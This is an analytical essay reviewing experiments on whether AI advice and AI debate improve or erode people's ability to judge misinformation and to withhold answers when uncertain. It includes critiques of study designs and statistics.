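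Researchers can check whether people have learned to reason better, rather than just learned the answers, by giving them new items to judge without the AI. People who learned only answers will do no better on these than before. Testing people again weeks later can also show whether a skill lasts, since they may do well at first only because the advice is fresh in their minds. Some experiments let people decline to answer, because good judgement includes recognising when you don't know, which a forced choice hides. Others record what people choose to read and for how long, to study how they search for and weigh evidence.

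### A month of real and fake news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues at MIT had people judge whether news headlines and pictures were real or AI-generated in three sessions, held in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged it again. After that, they judged four new items without the AI. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

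The researchers had tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so anyone who copied its answers should have scored close to 100%. People mostly followed it, changing their answer in 81% of conversations where they had started out wrong and in about 1% of those where they had started out right.

| What the researchers compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI and just before it, same items | +22.4 points in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
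| Start of the session, week 4 and week 0 | −6.8 points (p = 0.127) |
| New items just after the AI, week 4 and week 0 | −15.3 points (p < 0.001) |

The start of each later session is the best test of lasting skill, because by then people had not used the researchers' AI for two weeks. The 95% interval for the change by week 4 runs from −15.3 to +1.7 points, so people's unaided accuracy is unlikely to have improved by more than about two points. The study therefore supports the claim in its full title that the conversations "build no lasting discernment skills".

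The further claim that the AI made people worse has less support. Accuracy just after the conversations did fall, by about 13 points every two weeks on fakes and hardly at all on real items. If people had only become more willing to call everything real, their accuracy on real items would have risen, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fakes.

But the study had no group that judged the same items for a month without AI. Participants may have been bored by the third session, or the later fakes may have been harder. Each session had only four new items, so a 15-point drop is little more than half an item per person. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness after the conversations may have contributed, and they accept that a comparison group is needed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes ways to test what people can do once AI help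 ends, makes the same criticism.

### Feeling taught and being taught

Many participants thought they had learned something. Eighteen of the 67 began as sceptics and later credited the AI with teaching them. One complained in week 0 that the AI did not cite its sources, but said in week 4 that it had taught them to check a story against several sources. Another admitted to being "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the checking. The researchers sorted participants into five types from such comments, but the types are loose. They quote the "fairly passive" participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. Average unaided scores did not improve, so participants' sense of having learned is poor evidence that they did.

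The researchers also looked for conversation styles that correlated with better judgement of fakes. When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do better on new items afterwards (r = 0.29), though slightly worse while the AI was present (r = −0.18). When it asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards (r = −0.42). Playing devil's advocate, the style closest to debate, had the strongest negative correlation with accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.56), but that figure is based on only six cases. The researchers compared 21 strategies with three measures of accuracy, so a few correlations would look significant by chance.

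Other experiments have the comparison group that this one lacks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on mathematics and reading with 1,222 people. AI help improved their performance at first. When the researchers withdrew it after 10 to 15 minutes, performance dropped sharply and people gave up more readily. This is better evidence that AI can make people perform worse unaided, at least for a short time. But the AI was helping people solve problems, not arguing about whether a claim was true, and the researchers warn against extending the result to all tasks.

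The form of the help also matters. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Unrestricted help improved students' practice scores, but they then did worse on their own than students who had never had it. A version that supported students step by step, as a tutor would, avoided most of that harm.

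### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured doubt directly in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to give one. The researchers picked details that few websites mention, so that a model trained mainly on text would tend to invent them. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

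In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment showed recorded wrong answers instead. The figures in that experiment were 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The last three experiments also scored accuracy. Half the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among the rest, people were right 27.5% of the time alone and 9.2% with AI. (IBM Think, in its report on the research, gives these as figures for all the experimental conditions, but they leave out everyone with money at stake.) The fourth experiment, with 843 people, makes it possible to work out where the extra mistakes came from:

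| Condition | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| With AI, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Alone, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| With AI, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

With no money at stake, AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of questions left unanswered fell by 30 points, and the share of right answers fell by 17. A test that forced everyone to answer would have missed most of the harm done when AI led people to give a wrong answer instead of none.

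Money made people more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and overruled it more successfully. But their caution did not go far enough. If p is the probability of being right, answering earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

so it pays to answer only when p is above one half. On the published averages, people working alone would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and people with AI about 36 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

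In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. People withheld almost nothing (1%, compared with 35% without AI), so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

### More confidence or a lower bar?

The third experiment asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, those working alone averaged 30 and were right 28% of the time, so their average confidence closely matched their accuracy. Those with AI averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time.

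Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation, that people kept the same threshold and the AI raised their confidence above it. Somebody who is 76% sure has good reason to answer, even with money at stake. Comparing equally confident people with and without AI would help show which explanation is right. If the threshold has fallen, a reminder that it is fine to say "I don't know" might help, but it would do little for people who are sure of a wrong answer.

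The ratings may also have changed people's behaviour. In this experiment, people without AI withheld 17% of their answers, about half the share in the other experiments, perhaps because they could express doubt through a low rating instead.

### What a wrong adviser can reveal

When an AI system is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may have learned the answer from it. Questions that the AI almost always gets wrong rule out this explanation, because people gained almost no true information from its answers. They must have said "I don't know" less often because they had a plausible answer available.

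Participants did not know that the researchers had chosen the questions this way. If AI systems had usually been right when they used them before, it was reasonable to follow this one. The drop in right answers is stronger evidence of poor judgement, because some people must have given up an answer that would have counted as right. But the scoring exaggerates the loss a little. For example, when asked which vehicle a character drives, participants could answer "a car" and be counted right, while the model's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, was wrong.

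The experiments also cannot show that people defer to AI more than to another person, because no group received the same wrong answers from a person. Valerio Capraro told IBM Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas the participants' response to AI looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether". That comparison is limited because people can move partway towards someone's estimate of a number, but not towards their answer about a hairstyle or a pet.

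How much harm such deference does in ordinary use depends on how often the AI is right. Even on these questions, newer models such as GPT-5.5 were frequently correct. A better guide is a set of experiments in which the AI was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran three of these with more than 1,300 people. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives the results: people were right about 46% of the time without AI, 71% when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share r of questions, access to it leaves accuracy unchanged when

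0.71r + 0.31(1 − r) = 0.46

which gives r ≈ 0.38. On questions like these, then, people would have gained on average from any AI system that was right more than about two times in five, even though they followed many of its mistakes. Most current systems are probably well above that level on everyday questions. An average gain of this kind can still conceal a loss of doubt, and Shaw and Nave did not record whether people would have preferred to withhold an answer.

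### Reading debates between AI characters

Confidence and withheld answers show how sure people are, but not how they examined the evidence. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used an eye-tracker to test whether debate weakens confirmation bias. Forty university students explored eight controversial topics, such as whether humans should colonise space. For four topics, they used a search engine that displayed extracts for and against side by side. For the other four, they read a debate between characters played by GPT-4, such as an aerospace engineer or a resource economist, and could choose or edit the characters.

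Debate did no better than the search engine at drawing people's attention to opposing views or moving them from their original opinions. There was weak evidence that it helped the people most prone to confirmation bias look at the other side. But when people chose the characters for a debate, they chose more who agreed with them than who disagreed. The debates in the oversight experiments prevent this by always including an advocate for each answer.

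The measure of attention divides the time spent on each side by the number of characters on that side:

(T₁/N₁) / (T₁/N₁ + T₂/N₂)

T₁ is the time spent reading the N₁ characters who disagree with the reader, and T₂ is the time spent reading the N₂ who agree. The measure also adjusts for text length. A result above 0.5 is meant to indicate openness to opposing views, and both systems averaged above 0.5. But suppose someone picks one opponent and three allies, and reads the opponent for 60 seconds and the allies for 90 seconds in total, an average of 30 seconds each. The result is 60 / (60 + 30), or 0.67, even though this person spent more time reading their own side. Averaging the time per character corrects for the reader's choice of characters, which may account for much of the bias.

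The time people spent looking at opposing material also does not show that they weighed it. People found the search engine's academic extracts hard to read, and Shi and colleagues think this may be why they looked at it for longer there. The topics had no agreed right answer either, so a change of opinion could not count as an improvement.

A later study, *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), comes closer to measuring reasoning. Junior researchers discussed academic papers with one AI agent or several. Both versions helped them practise critical thinking and produce more distinct viewpoints, and those with several agents spent most of their effort analysing the different answers. They also rated their own critical thinking more highly, but the month-long news study gives reason to distrust such ratings. They produced the viewpoints with the agents' help,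 so the results don't show what they could do alone.

### Lasting effects of two-sided debate

These studies show that people can give much better answers with an AI system but be no better at judging the next item without it. They also show that a wrong answer from an AI can remove justified doubts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people using a single AI system.

The experiments on two-sided debate have mostly not measured what people keep afterwards. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports accuracy and calibration only for claims that people had just heard debated. Carro and colleagues asked one group a related question that the debate had not covered, but it was on the same topic and in the same sitting. No experiment on AI debate with human judges appears to have tested people on new topics weeks later.

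There is slightly more evidence about how often judges decline to answer. Published results from Parrish and colleagues' 2022 experiment with written rebuttals imply that judges abstained on about 7% of questions after reading arguments for both sides and about 8% after reading only quotations. So debate did not make them noticeably more willing to answer. But the experiment was small, and people, not AI systems, wrote the arguments.

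Debate might preserve doubt better than a single adviser does, because two opposed answers leave people with no single answer to copy. It might also teach them more. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people recommended physical exercises with AI help. Those who received contrastive explanations, which set one option against another, did better on their own immediately afterwards than those whose explanations covered only one option. But in a debate, the debaters find the objections for the judge, just as the news chatbot did the checking for its users, and people may get better at finding objections only if they do it themselves.

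To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to debates, a single adviser or no AI, then test them weeks later on new claims, which they could decline to judge. This study would need to be larger than most debate experiments so far. If everyone judged a single new claim, it would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. Asking each person about several claims would reduce that number, but participants would have to return for the second test, and more than a quarter of those who began the news study dropped out before the end.
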